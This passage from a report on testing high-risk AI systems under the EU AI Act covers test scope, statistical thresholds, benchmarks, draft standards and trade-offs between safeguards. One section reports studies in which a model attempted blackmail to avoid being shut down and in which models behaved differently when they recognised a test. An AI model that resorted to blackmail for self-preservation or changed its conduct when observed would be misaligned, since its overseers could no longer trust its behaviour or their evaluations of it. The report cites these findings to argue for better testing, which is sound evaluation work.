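Users can also improve results. In the screening example, recruiters correct 80 of the 100 wrong scores. A provider can't tell from the model's accuracy whether users will correct its errors or add to them, so there is a strong case for testing the model and its users together when harm depends on what a person does with the output.

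### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known example of a wider test changing the assessment of a medical system is a model that hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a supplier of hospital record software, had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The area under the curve is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

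*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre in 2018 and 2019. The area under the curve was 0.63. At the alert threshold used in the study, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), while raising alerts in 18% of all stays.

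Epic objected that the study had not allowed for the tuning hospitals should do before using the model. This is a fair criticism of the Michigan figures, but it also means that a hospital that had not tuned the model could not use Epic's own figures to predict how it would perform. In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changed how it defined the onset of sepsis, and begun recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before use.

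Later work at Michigan found that the timing of predictions also mattered. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) used about 77,000 hospital stays from 2018 to 2020. The old model's area under the curve was 0.62 when the analysis included every prediction made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, but it fell to 0.47 when the analysis left out predictions made after doctors had begun to suspect and treat sepsis. An alert is most useful before the doctor suspects sepsis, and in that period the model did no better than chance. Neither study tested the overhauled version.

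### Systems that recognise a test

The sepsis model calculated scores the same way whether or not anyone was testing it. Systems built on large language models may behave differently during testing, because the model can detect signs that a situation is artificial.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave models access to emails at an invented company, which revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it treated the situation as real in its written reasoning, and in 6.5% of those in which it treated the situation as a test. The two sets of runs may have differed in other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that recognising the test changed the model's behaviour.

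Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* because they intervened in the models' reasoning. Increasing the models' awareness of being tested made covert actions, such as concealing information, less frequent, and removing that awareness made these actions more frequent.

Both experiments tested 2025 models for deliberate misconduct, so they don't establish that a screening tool would score test CVs differently from real ones. The possibility is still worth checking when a tool uses such a model, because passing a test that the model can easily recognise is weak evidence of how it will behave in use. This matters particularly if the test CVs share a template or name companies that don't exist. The provider could mix test CVs with ordinary applications and compare their scores with those of real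 applicants who have similar histories.

### When the supplier changes the model

Suppose the screening tool sends each CV to a general-purpose model that another company runs. The provider tests the tool in January, and the supplier updates the model in March. The old model scored 100 qualified applicants in 10,000 too low, and the new one scores 150 too low. If recruiters still accept 20% of those scores, wrongful rejections rise from 20 to 30 per 10,000, and the tool exceeds its limit even though the provider hasn't changed its own software.

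An update can break a system even if the new model is just as capable. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave GPT-4 the same 50 programming problems in March and June 2023. The share of answers that ran directly as code fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the later version added formatting marks around the code. A person could have deleted the marks in seconds, but a system that passed the answers straight to another program would have failed.

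Article 43 of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. Broadly, a substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The provider can't know whether a supplier's update affects compliance without testing the updated system, so in practice the duty to reassess depends on a test that Article 9(8) doesn't expressly require.

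Providers can reduce the problem by contract. Article 25 already requires a written agreement with suppliers of components for a high-risk system, and this agreement could oblige the supplier to keep the tested version available for a fixed period and give notice before withdrawing it. ISO/IEC's specification suggests continuous testing for systems that can change their behaviour in use. For the screening tool, this could mean running a fixed set of CVs through the model every night and repeating the full test with recruiters if the scores change by more than an agreed amount.

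### Testing in real-world conditions

Article 9(7) permits tests in real-world conditions but doesn't require them. *Article 60* of the AI Act sets the rules for such tests outside regulatory sandboxes (schemes for trying out new systems under an authority's supervision). The rules originally covered only the listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, extended them to AI in products such as medical devices. A new article, *Art. 60a AI Act*, lets member states allow similar tests for further products, including cars and aircraft, if they first adopt a framework for the tests.

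The provider must submit a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, and obtain its approval. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. The provider must also register the test, which may last six months, with a possible extension of another six. Participants must give free and informed consent beforehand, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* sets out. Article 60 also requires that people can reverse or disregard the system's outputs.

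Under the Act, the plan for a real-world test, which providers may choose not to run, must describe the test's "geographical, population and temporal scope". Article 9 doesn't require this much detail about the scope of ordinary tests.

Real-world tests can miss problems too. If applicants with employment gaps are half as likely to consent as others, they will make up about 670 of 10,000 participants, compared with 1,250 of 10,000 ordinary applicants. At the same risk per person, the test would find about 11 wrongful rejections, compared with 20 in ordinary use. Recruiters may also be more or less careful when they know that someone can reverse the decision. A six-month test that starts in January misses the autumn intake of graduates.

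A real-world test covers conditions that a laboratory can't easily reproduce, such as workload, interruptions and how staff actually use a score. The definition in prEN 18228 includes non-technical aspects and gives a usability study as an example, so a provider could use such a test to check whether recruiters understand its warnings.

### A method for checking compliance

Assessors also need a way to decide which tests to ask for. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, December 2025) sets out a method that starts from 11 broad requirements. Seven are the principles of trustworthy AI, such as transparency and human oversight, that the Commission's expert group published before the Act. The other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. The method divides these 11 into 48 narrower requirements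 and assigns 66 verification activities to them, drawing on standards, audit manuals and research papers.

Each activity is either a control or a test. A control examines an organisation's procedures, records and safeguards, for example by confirming that someone has assigned responsibilities. A test measures how the system behaves. The method also labels each activity by its target: the data, the model, the processes around them or the final product. An assessor can use the labels to see whether a provider has, say, tested the model thoroughly but never the final product.

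Of the 66 activities, 13 are tests. Five of these cover robustness and accuracy, including stress tests, simulated attacks and a check on whether the model's stated confidence matches its results. All seven activities for human oversight are controls. For instance, an assessor confirms that an operator can take over from the system, but no activity measures how often operators notice that they should. The chatbot study suggests that this measurement could matter more than whether an override exists.

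Only one of the nine risk management activities under Article 9 is a test, and it consists of continuous checks for anomalies and new hazards after release. Tests before release appear under other headings, so an assessor who follows the whole method will ask for them, but one who uses only the risk management list could approve a system without seeing any test of whether its risk control measures work. Buscemi and colleagues describe the method as neither exhaustive nor prescriptive, so an assessor could add such a test.

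The case study applies the method to a system that the Swedish truck maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. Engineers tested early models under heavy simulated traffic and tried artificial attacks on the system. The plan also includes watching for changes in network traffic when a vehicle's firmware is updated, which addresses the choices of version and time. The case study matches checks to legal requirements, but it reports no detection rates and doesn't compare the verdicts that different scopes would have produced. It supports the claim that assessors can apply the method to a real product, but it doesn't yet show that the method catches unsafe products.

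### Evidence for a minimum scope

Standards writers could require every provider to test certain things, such as the finished system with its human users. To choose these requirements well, they would need records that link what each provider tested before release, and what it found, to the harm that followed in use. Each record would describe the test by the same six choices, so that researchers could see which conditions the provider had left out.

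Suppose researchers collect such records for 200 systems that people use to make decisions. Of the 80 whose providers did not test with users, 24 (30%) later exceed their limits on harm, compared with 12 (10%) of the 120 whose providers did. The difference suggests that testing with users helps, but careful providers may both run more tests and build better systems. It is equally important to include systems that were not tested with users and caused no trouble, because almost any omission would look dangerous if the records covered only failures.

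Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by re-examining the 24 failures. If each provider had kept a copy of the version it released, an independent team could run the missing test on that copy. If the test reveals the problem in 18 of the 24 systems, providers could probably have found it before release. If it reveals the problem in only three, requiring the test would add cost and prevent few failures. The team should also run the test on some systems that caused no harm, to find out how often it would have blocked the release of a safe one. If a system depends on an outside supplier's model, the supplier would also have to keep the old version of that model.

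Few such records will exist before the rules for the listed uses apply in December 2027. Medical devices could supply some earlier, since the Michigan studies already pair a supplier's figures with results from a hospital. In the meantime, a standard could extend Article 60's required description of place, population and period to every test plan, and add the version and the misuses tested. Providers wouldn't have to test more, but researchers could use the resulting records to work out a minimum.

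## Metrics and probabilistic thresholds

After choosing what to test, a provider has to decide what to measure and what result is good enough. Article 9(8) of the AI Act requires "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, but the Act defines neither term. The European Commission's slides on Article 9 quote the phrase without explaining what makes a threshold probabilistic.

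A metric is a rule that turns test results into a number, such as wrongful rejections per 10,000 applications. A threshold is the value that separates a pass from a fail. If a test has 95% confidence, a system whose true failure rate is above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing it.

"Probabilistic" could describe the threshold, which limits the probability of a failure, or the verdict, which the provider reaches with a stated probability of error. The first reading fits the grammar better, but such a threshold is easy to meet by luck.

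### How a bad tool can pass

Suppose the limit for the CV-screening tool is 1 wrongful rejection in 500 applications, but its true rate is 1 in 250. The provider passes the tool if the rate in the test is no higher than the limit.

| Applications tested | Most wrongful rejections allowed | Chance that the tool passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 67% |
| 500 | 1 | 41% |
| 1,500 | 3 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.04% |

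In each case the provider fixed a metric and a threshold in advance, so even the test of 100 applications arguably satisfies the wording of Article 9(8). A larger sample helps, but this pass rule makes no allowance for sampling error, so a tool with a true rate just over 1 in 500 would pass even the largest test more than half the time.

Whether the tool passes also depends on who bears the burden of proof. In the usable notice, the provider reported 20 wrongful rejections in 10,000 applications against a limit of 25. The tool passes if only the estimate has to meet the limit. It fails if the provider must show with 95% confidence that the true rate is within the limit, because the result is compatible with a rate of up to 29 per 10,000. (The notice gave 31 because its range left 2.5% at each end, while this calculation leaves 5% at one end.) The tool passes if an authority must show with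 95% confidence that the rate is too high, because the rate could be as low as 13. This last rule gives providers an incentive to test as little as possible, since a smaller sample makes it harder to show that the rate is too high.

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, also ask how much of the uncertainty range must fall on the right side of the threshold, and find that the Act leaves the choice open. If the provider bears the burden of proof, a test of 10,000 applications must produce 16 or fewer wrongful rejections to show a rate of at most 25 per 10,000. A tool with a true rate of 20 per 10,000 would need a test of about 60,000 applications to have an 80% chance of passing.

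### The zero-failure bound

The simplest test that includes a confidence level is one that allows no failures. If each trial fails with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

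The provider therefore needs about 1,500 applications with no wrongful rejection to show, at 95% confidence, that the screening tool wrongly rejects at most 1 applicant in 500. The 95% level is only a convention. At 90% confidence the number falls to about 1,150, and at 99% it rises to about 2,300.

A single failure doesn't have to condemn the tool, but the provider then needs more trials. The calculation adds the probability of exactly one failure:

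(1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) = 0.05

For a rate of 1 in 500, this gives about 2,370 applications. Allowing more failures makes the test longer but makes good tools more likely to pass, as the last column shows for a tool with half the permitted rate.

| Wrongful rejections allowed | Applications needed to show at most 1 in 500 | Chance that a tool with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 passes |
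|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 22% |
| 1 | 2,370 | 31% |
| 2 | 3,150 | 39% |
| 12 | 9,720 | 82% |

The shortest test is therefore cheap but fails nearly four in five tools that are twice as safe as required. A standard that set only a confidence level would protect applicants, but small providers might be able to afford only the shortest test, which they would be likely to fail.

"Prior defined" should also cover the number of trials. Suppose a provider plans the zero-failure test, sees one wrongful rejection, and extends the test to 2,370 applications, then sees a second and extends it to 3,150. A tool exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each stage on its own, but about a 9% chance of passing one of the three. A provider can use statistical methods that correct for repeated looks at the data if it chooses one before testing starts.

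A tool that passes at 95% confidence can have less than a 95% chance of being within the limit. Suppose 50 tools with failure rates just over the limit of 1 in 500 and 50 with rates of 1 in 1,000 all take the zero-failure test. On average, about 2.5 of the first group and 11 of the second pass, so roughly 18% of the tools that pass are over the limit. To calculate this share, an authority that sees only the passes would need to know how many of the submitted tools were over the limit.

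### Small groups and rare harms

To show a failure rate of at most 1 in 500 for a group that makes up 2% of applicants, the provider needs 1,500 applications from that group. A random sample would need about 75,000 applications to include that many, which is nearly two years of applications at 40,000 a year. The provider's test of 10,000 would include only about 200 from the group, and finding no failures among them would show only that the group's failure rate is below about 1 in 67.

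Sampling the at-risk group directly is much faster than sampling at random. In the screening example, the only applicants wrongly rejected were qualified people with employment gaps, who make up 5% of the pool. If nobody else is at risk, an overall rate of 1 in 500 corresponds to 1 in 25 for this group, and the provider can show that the group meets this rate by testing 75 of its applications without a failure. A random sample of 1,500 would contain about 75 applications from the group. The other 1,425 are useful only for finding failures the provider didn't expect, so skipping them saves money but leaves the provider relying on its own hazard analysis to have identified everyone at risk.

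Rare harms are harder to test for. To show that the tool causes an applicant's dismissal at most once in 20,000 applications, the provider would need about 60,000 applications with no dismissal, or eighteen months of use. If the provider's own estimate of 1 in 20,000 is right, the test would produce three dismissals on average, and the tool would pass only 5% of the time. No one should run such a test anyway, because real people could lose their jobs.

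The provider can instead test the steps that lead to the harm. Suppose the tool reveals an application only if it picks the wrong contact and a separate check then fails to block the message. If the provider shows that each step fails at most once in 141 cases, the combined rate is at most about 1 in 20,000. Showing this takes about 420 trials of each step with no failure, and none of them needs to reach a real employer. Confidence in the combined rate falls to about 90%. The wrong contacts in the second test must also resemble those that arise in use, because an unusual CV that confuses the first step may also confuse the check.

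### What the calculation assumes

All these sample sizes assume that trials are independent. Suppose the provider writes 1,500 test CVs by making ten versions of each of 150 templates. If all versions of a template succeed or fail together, the test has only 150 independent trials, and a result with no failures shows a failure rate below 1 in 50 rather than 1 in 500. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe the same problem in skin cancer detection, where one patient may supply several images.

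Running the same CV repeatedly doesn't show how a system will perform on other CVs. NIST's *New Report* summarises NIST AI 800-3, a February 2026 publication that separates two meanings of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in a test, while generalised accuracy is performance on the wider set of similar questions they come from. The publication analysed results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The uncertainty is larger for generalised accuracy, so two models can differ clearly on the benchmark without a clear difference in generalised accuracy. A threshold under Article 9(8) is meant to protect future applicants, so the provider needs the generalised figure.

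NIST's statistical models also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For the screening tool, this would show whether every applicant runs a small risk of wrongful rejection or the same few applicants are wrongly rejected every time, which a single failure rate can't show.

The bound also applies only to the population the test cases came from. Matching the test set to the applicant pool on one characteristic at a time may not be enough. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that a test set can have the right shares of women and of Black people but misrepresent Black women, so that the provider overlooks discrimination against them.

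Every change to the system restarts the count. If a supplier updates the tool's underlying model every six months, each version handles about 20,000 applications. Even a perfect record over that period would show only that the rate is at most about 1 in 6,700, so the provider could never directly demonstrate a rate of 1 in 20,000 for a version still in use. The same model may also perform differently depending on the interface, so a provider that tests through one interface and sells another has not tested its product. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports such differences after comparing answers to the same questions through a developer interface and through the chat product.

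Finally, someone has to recognise each failure. If the panel that reviews rejected applicants misses half of the wrongful rejections, 1,500 trials with no recorded failure show only that the true rate is at most 1 in 250, and the provider needs 3,000 such trials to show that it is at most 1 in 500. A panel can also make a good tool look worse than it is. If it wrongly labels a rejection as unfair in 1 of every 500 applications, it would record about three failures in 1,500 for a tool that made none.

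### Accuracy and wrongful rejection

A provider can meet every statistical condition and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose two screening tools each score 10,000 applicants, of whom 4,000 are qualified.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants scored too low | 100 | 30 |
| Unqualified applicants scored too high | 0 | 170 |
| Accuracy (share of all scores that are right) | 99% | 98% |
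| Precision (share of high scores that go to qualified people) | 100% | 95.9% |
| Recall (share of qualified people who get a high score) | 97.5% | 99.3% |
| F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| Wrongful rejections, if recruiters accept one in five of the scores that are too low | 20 | 6 |

Tool A has better accuracy, precision and F1 than the other tool, but it wrongly rejects more than three times as many applicants. Its advantage is that it sends recruiters no unqualified candidates. Accuracy counts an employer's wasted half-hour the same as an applicant's lost chance of a job. Of the four standard metrics, only recall is higher for the tool that harms fewer applicants.

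The problem is worse when the dangerous cases are rare. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program could score about as well by always answering "no melanoma". They recommend reporting metrics separately because a combined score such as F1 hides which kind of error the system makes.

The word "accuracy" in Article 15 doesn't commit a provider to the statistical metric of that name. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the Commission's request to the standards bodies uses the word to mean a system's ability to do its task, and distinguishes this from statistical accuracy. The Act's documentation rules also require providers to justify their metrics for the particular system. A provider that reported 99% accuracy as its only metric for Tool A would find it hard to justify that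 choice, since the main harm it identified was wrongful rejection.

Even recall can mislead if the labels are poor. Providers often have no independent record of who was qualified, so they may compare the tool's scores with past recruiters' decisions. If those recruiters marked people down for employment gaps, a tool that learned to do the same would have perfect recall. To discover the problem, the provider would need another source, such as a panel that reassesses the applications.

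### A review of 445 benchmarks

Providers that build on language models may rely on published benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models. A benchmark's construct validity is how well it measures what it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the construct validity of 445 benchmarks from leading machine learning and language-processing conferences. They screened 46,114 articles, and 29 expert reviewers assessed those that remained.

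| Feature | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Less than 10% |

Of the benchmarks that defined what they measured, 47.8% addressed a concept with no agreed meaning, such as harmlessness. A provider that reported a high "harmlessness" score would still have to explain which harms the benchmark covered.

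Test questions can also unintentionally favour models. Bean and colleagues give the example of mathematics exams that ban calculators. The examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how it handles larger numbers. A model's score on neatly formatted CVs might likewise predict little about how it handles scanned ones.

The review covered academic papers up to 2024 and left out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, so it doesn't measure what providers of high-risk systems do. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately. But the 16.0% figure concerns a feature that is easy to check, and it suggests that a provider who takes both the metric and the reporting style from the research literature will probably end up without a confidence level.

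In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced AI 800-2, a voluntary draft guide covering language models and AI agents, in January 2026. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the guide recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against generalising too far from a score. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 runs with 14 models and points to a gap between benchmark performance and outcomes in use. Better error bars would not close that gap, because they describe uncertainty about the benchmark score and not about the harm.

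### What "demonstrably appropriate" could mean

The Joint Research Centre asks for general requirements to ensure that a provider's metrics and thresholds are "demonstrably appropriate and effective", along with methods for measuring accuracy reliably. It doesn't expect a standard to supply the numbers for every system.

For the screening tool, the provider would have to show why it counts wrongful rejections, why it chose 25 in 10,000, and why its test supports the claim that the tool stays below that figure. The last is the easiest to standardise. A horizontal standard could require every provider to state the number of trials, the number of failures, the confidence level and the rule for stopping the test, without setting a failure rate. A larger sample would not settle whether 25 in 10,000 is low enough, because that depends on how much risk is acceptable.

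Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that standards will go much beyond procedure, because high-risk uses vary and scientists do not agree on acceptable error rates. They expect providers to make the main value judgements and enforcement authorities to review them. Their argument is persuasive for failure rates but applies much less to confidence levels, which mean the same thing for a screening tool and a medical scanner.

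Other guidance can easily omit the failure rate itself. Under accuracy and uncertainty, the verification method of Buscemi and colleagues lists only a calibration check, which tests whether a model's stated confidence matches its results. A model that states 70% confidence in each answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it is wrong three times in ten.

Robustness is the ability to keep performing when conditions change. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that a provider must specify which aspect of performance should stay stable and which disturbances the system must withstand. For example, a recruitment tool might need to give the same score when an applicant changes the file format or reorders the sections of a CV. In its standardisation request, the Commission recognises that standards need to offer at least a range of technical options for such tests, but according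 to the paper, the planned standards did not yet do so.

### The draft standard on accuracy and robustness

CEN began a project on accuracy and robustness in May 2025 under the number prEN 18229-2. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that it was still being drafted in January 2026 and expected it to cover how to select, measure and validate accuracy metrics and what to document. The draft on transparency now has that number. In July 2026, the list in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, included no part on accuracy or robustness.

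The subject has since returned as two projects, Part 4 on accuracy and Part 5 on robustness. The German standards body DIN lists both with a start date of 4 August 2026, so the European committee appears to have split the original draft. According to CEN's public summary, Part 4 will provide "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance for accuracy of AI systems" in any sector. The summary doesn't mention thresholds, sample sizes or confidence.

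DIN's record for the 2026 draft of Part 2 still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but its summary is about transparency. A guide to robustness from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, also refers providers to Part 2 under the old title, so they could buy a standard on the wrong subject.

Starting in August 2026 leaves sixteen months to finish both standards and have them cited before the rules for the listed uses apply. Text from the original project may speed up the work. Providers who must choose thresholds before then can consult international drafts, including a revision of ISO/IEC 4213 on measuring the performance of classification and recommendation systems. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* is a draft on statistical methods for robustness. Neither draft gives a presumption of conformity.

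The Act's second route is Article 15(2), which, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, requires the Commission to work with bodies such as metrology (measurement) authorities to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues could not establish whether anyone was developing such benchmarks.

### Linking test results to harm in use

A common threshold would make sense only if systems that meet it cause less harm than systems that don't. To check this, researchers would need test results and records of harm for many systems that do the same job. Suppose they collect both for 60 screening tools and find that 21 exceed the agreed limit on wrongful rejections in use.

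| Threshold applied to the test results | Tools that pass | Over the limit in use | Tools that fail | Over the limit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of at least 98% | 40 | 14 (35%) | 20 | 7 (35%) |
| At most 25 wrongful rejections in 10,000, at 95% confidence | 30 | 3 (10%) | 30 | 18 (60%) |

In these invented results, the accuracy threshold would be useless, because tools that pass it are as likely to cause excessive harm as tools that fail. The second threshold separates harmful tools from acceptable ones well, but it would also have blocked 12 tools that stayed within the limit. Standards writers could use these figures to decide whether a longer test that fails fewer good tools would be worth running.

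Records of harm would be the hardest to collect, because employers rarely learn that they rejected a qualified person. Auditors can reduce the work by looking where they expect errors. For every 10,000 applications in the screening example, recruiters reject about 720 people with gaps and low scores, and 20 of those rejections are wrongful. Reviewing those 720 files would find all 20 but miss any harm to other applicants, so auditors should also draw a smaller random sample from the rest. NIST (2026) has drafted TEVV-Athlon, a framework for assessing the real-world impact and outcomes of AI systems, which may help researchers record such results consistently.

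Researchers would have to collect much of this evidence before a threshold becomes compulsory. Once it does, tools that fail will not reach the market, so nobody will be able to observe how much harm they would have caused. Developers will also start to design for the test. Bean and colleagues warn that repeated efforts to improve on a popular benchmark produce techniques specific to that benchmark. A test body could slow this by keeping its CVs secret and replacing them regularly, and by repeating the comparison with harm in use for each new generation of tools.

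## Interactions between the requirements

A provider can test every safeguard properly against a good metric and still misjudge the finished system, because safeguards that work well alone may interfere with one another. Article 9(4) is the AI Act's only general rule on such interactions.

### What the Act asks for

Article 9(4), which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, requires risk management measures to give "due consideration" to how the requirements of Articles 8 to 15 affect one another when applied together. It doesn't require providers to test for these effects, and a provider could argue that a discussion recorded in minutes amounts to due consideration.

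Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include "the decisions about any possible trade-off made" in the technical solutions that a provider adopts to comply with the same requirements (European Commission, *Annex 4*, point 2(b)). An authority can therefore ask why a provider gave up some accuracy for robustness. But a provider that never noticed a conflict has no decision to record. The European Union's 2026 amendment simplifies documentation for smaller companies, which may shorten these records further.

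### Dependencies, trade-offs and interactions

Suppose a city uses an AI tool to decide claims for housing benefit. Its safeguards can affect one another in several ways.

In a dependency, one measure works only if another is in place. For example, an official who reviews last year's refusals needs logs of how the tool reached them.

In a trade-off, a change that improves one outcome worsens another. Keeping the logs longer lets the city trace more old mistakes, but it also means a leak would expose more people's data.

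In an interaction, the effect of one measure on a particular harm changes when another measure is present. For measures A and B, the size of the interaction is:

I = R(A and B) − R(A) − R(B) + R(neither)

R is the risk of that harm when the measures in brackets are in place. If I is zero, each measure removes as much risk in combination as it does alone. If I is positive, the pair removes less than the sum of the separate reductions, and if I is negative, it removes more.

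Suppose the tool wrongly refuses 10 of every 1,000 claims without either safeguard. Adding only a human reviewer who rereads each refusal lowers this to 6. Adding only explanations, shown to the caseworker who enters the decision, lowers it to 8, because caseworkers notice mistakes such as an old address.

| Measures | Wrongful refusals per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Human reviewer | 6 |
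| Explanations | 8 |
| Both | 7 |

I = 7 − 6 − 8 + 10 = 3

The separate reductions add up to 6, so a provider that tested each measure alone would expect 4 wrongful refusals with both. The actual figure is 7, because reviewers read the explanation before the file and tend to accept it. As a result, a reviewer prevents only one wrongful refusal with explanations, compared with four without them. If the limit were 5 per 1,000, the provider would wrongly expect to pass.

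A dependency also makes I nonzero. Suppose a warning on uncertain cases has no effect unless a reviewer acts on it. The risk is 10 with neither measure, 10 with the warning alone, 6 with the reviewer alone and 4 with both, so I = 4 − 10 − 6 + 10 = −2.

A positive I doesn't prove that one measure undermines the other. Reviewers alone let 60% of the errors through, and explanations alone let 80% through. If the two worked independently, 48% would get past both, or 4.8 per 1,000, and I would be 0.8, only because both measures sometimes catch the same error. The other 2.2 comes from the reviewers' reduced attention. Two independent checks that each catch 90% of errors would leave 0.1 per 1,000 and give an I of 8.1, even though neither should be removed. A standard that used the formula would therefore also need to compare the pair with the better single measure. In the benefits example, the pair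 leaves 7 errors per 1,000 and reviewers alone leave 6, so the city should drop the explanations or change how reviewers see them.

### Fairness criteria that cannot all hold

Providers can predict some trade-offs by arithmetic, without a test. Suppose a court uses a tool to flag people who are likely to reoffend in two groups of 1,000. In both groups, 80% of the people it flags do reoffend, and it flags 80% of those who reoffend.

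| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Others flagged | 100 | 40 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Share of these wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

By two common measures the tool treats the groups alike, yet a harmless person in group 1 is four times as likely to receive a flag. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, derived the relationship behind this result:

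FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool flags, p is the share of the group that reoffends, PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but p differs, FPR must also differ, unless the tool never flags anyone who does not reoffend.

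The dispute behind the paper concerned COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the score had wrongly rated about 45% of Black defendants and about 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The score's developer replied that a given score meant much the same for both groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for numerical scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions: a given score corresponds to the same probability of reoffending in each group, people who reoffend have the same average score in each group, and so do people who don't. All three can hold only if the groups reoffend at equal rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

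The theorems apply to recorded outcomes, which may themselves be biased. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in p reflects policing. But better records won't remove the conflict unless they show that the true rates are equal. A standard can't sensibly require a provider to meet all these criteria at once. It could require the provider to state which criterion it gave up and who is worse off as a result. Annex IV already covers this kind of decision.

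### Privacy, robustness and accuracy

Other conflicts depend on the training method. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can influence a model, usually by capping the influence of each training example and adding random noise. A model learns about a small group from few examples, so the cap and noise obscure more of what it could learn about that group.

In one experiment from *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) trained a model to classify gender from 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones. Differentially private training reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces, widening an existing gap. A provider that reported only overall accuracy would hardly notice the wider gap, since the test set may also contain few people from the smaller group.

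Making a model more robust can also reduce its accuracy. Developers often improve robustness through adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs slightly altered to fool it. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Adversarial training raised their larger model's accuracy under a strong attack from 3.5% to 45.8%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered photographs from 95.2% to 87.3%.

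*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical example in which the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable. Each input has one feature that indicates the right answer 95% of the time and that an attacker can't reverse. It also has many weak features that together predict the answer almost perfectly, but an attacker can reverse them with small changes. To exceed 95% accuracy, a model has to rely on the weak features. The paper's theorem implies that a model with 99% ordinary accuracy in this example can have at most 19% accuracy under attack.

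Real data need not have this structure. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that images from different classes in common datasets differ by more than attackers usually change an image. A model can therefore, in principle, be both accurate and robust on such data, and they attributed the observed loss to current training methods. A standard that treated the trade-off as unavoidable would give providers an excuse to stop looking for better methods.

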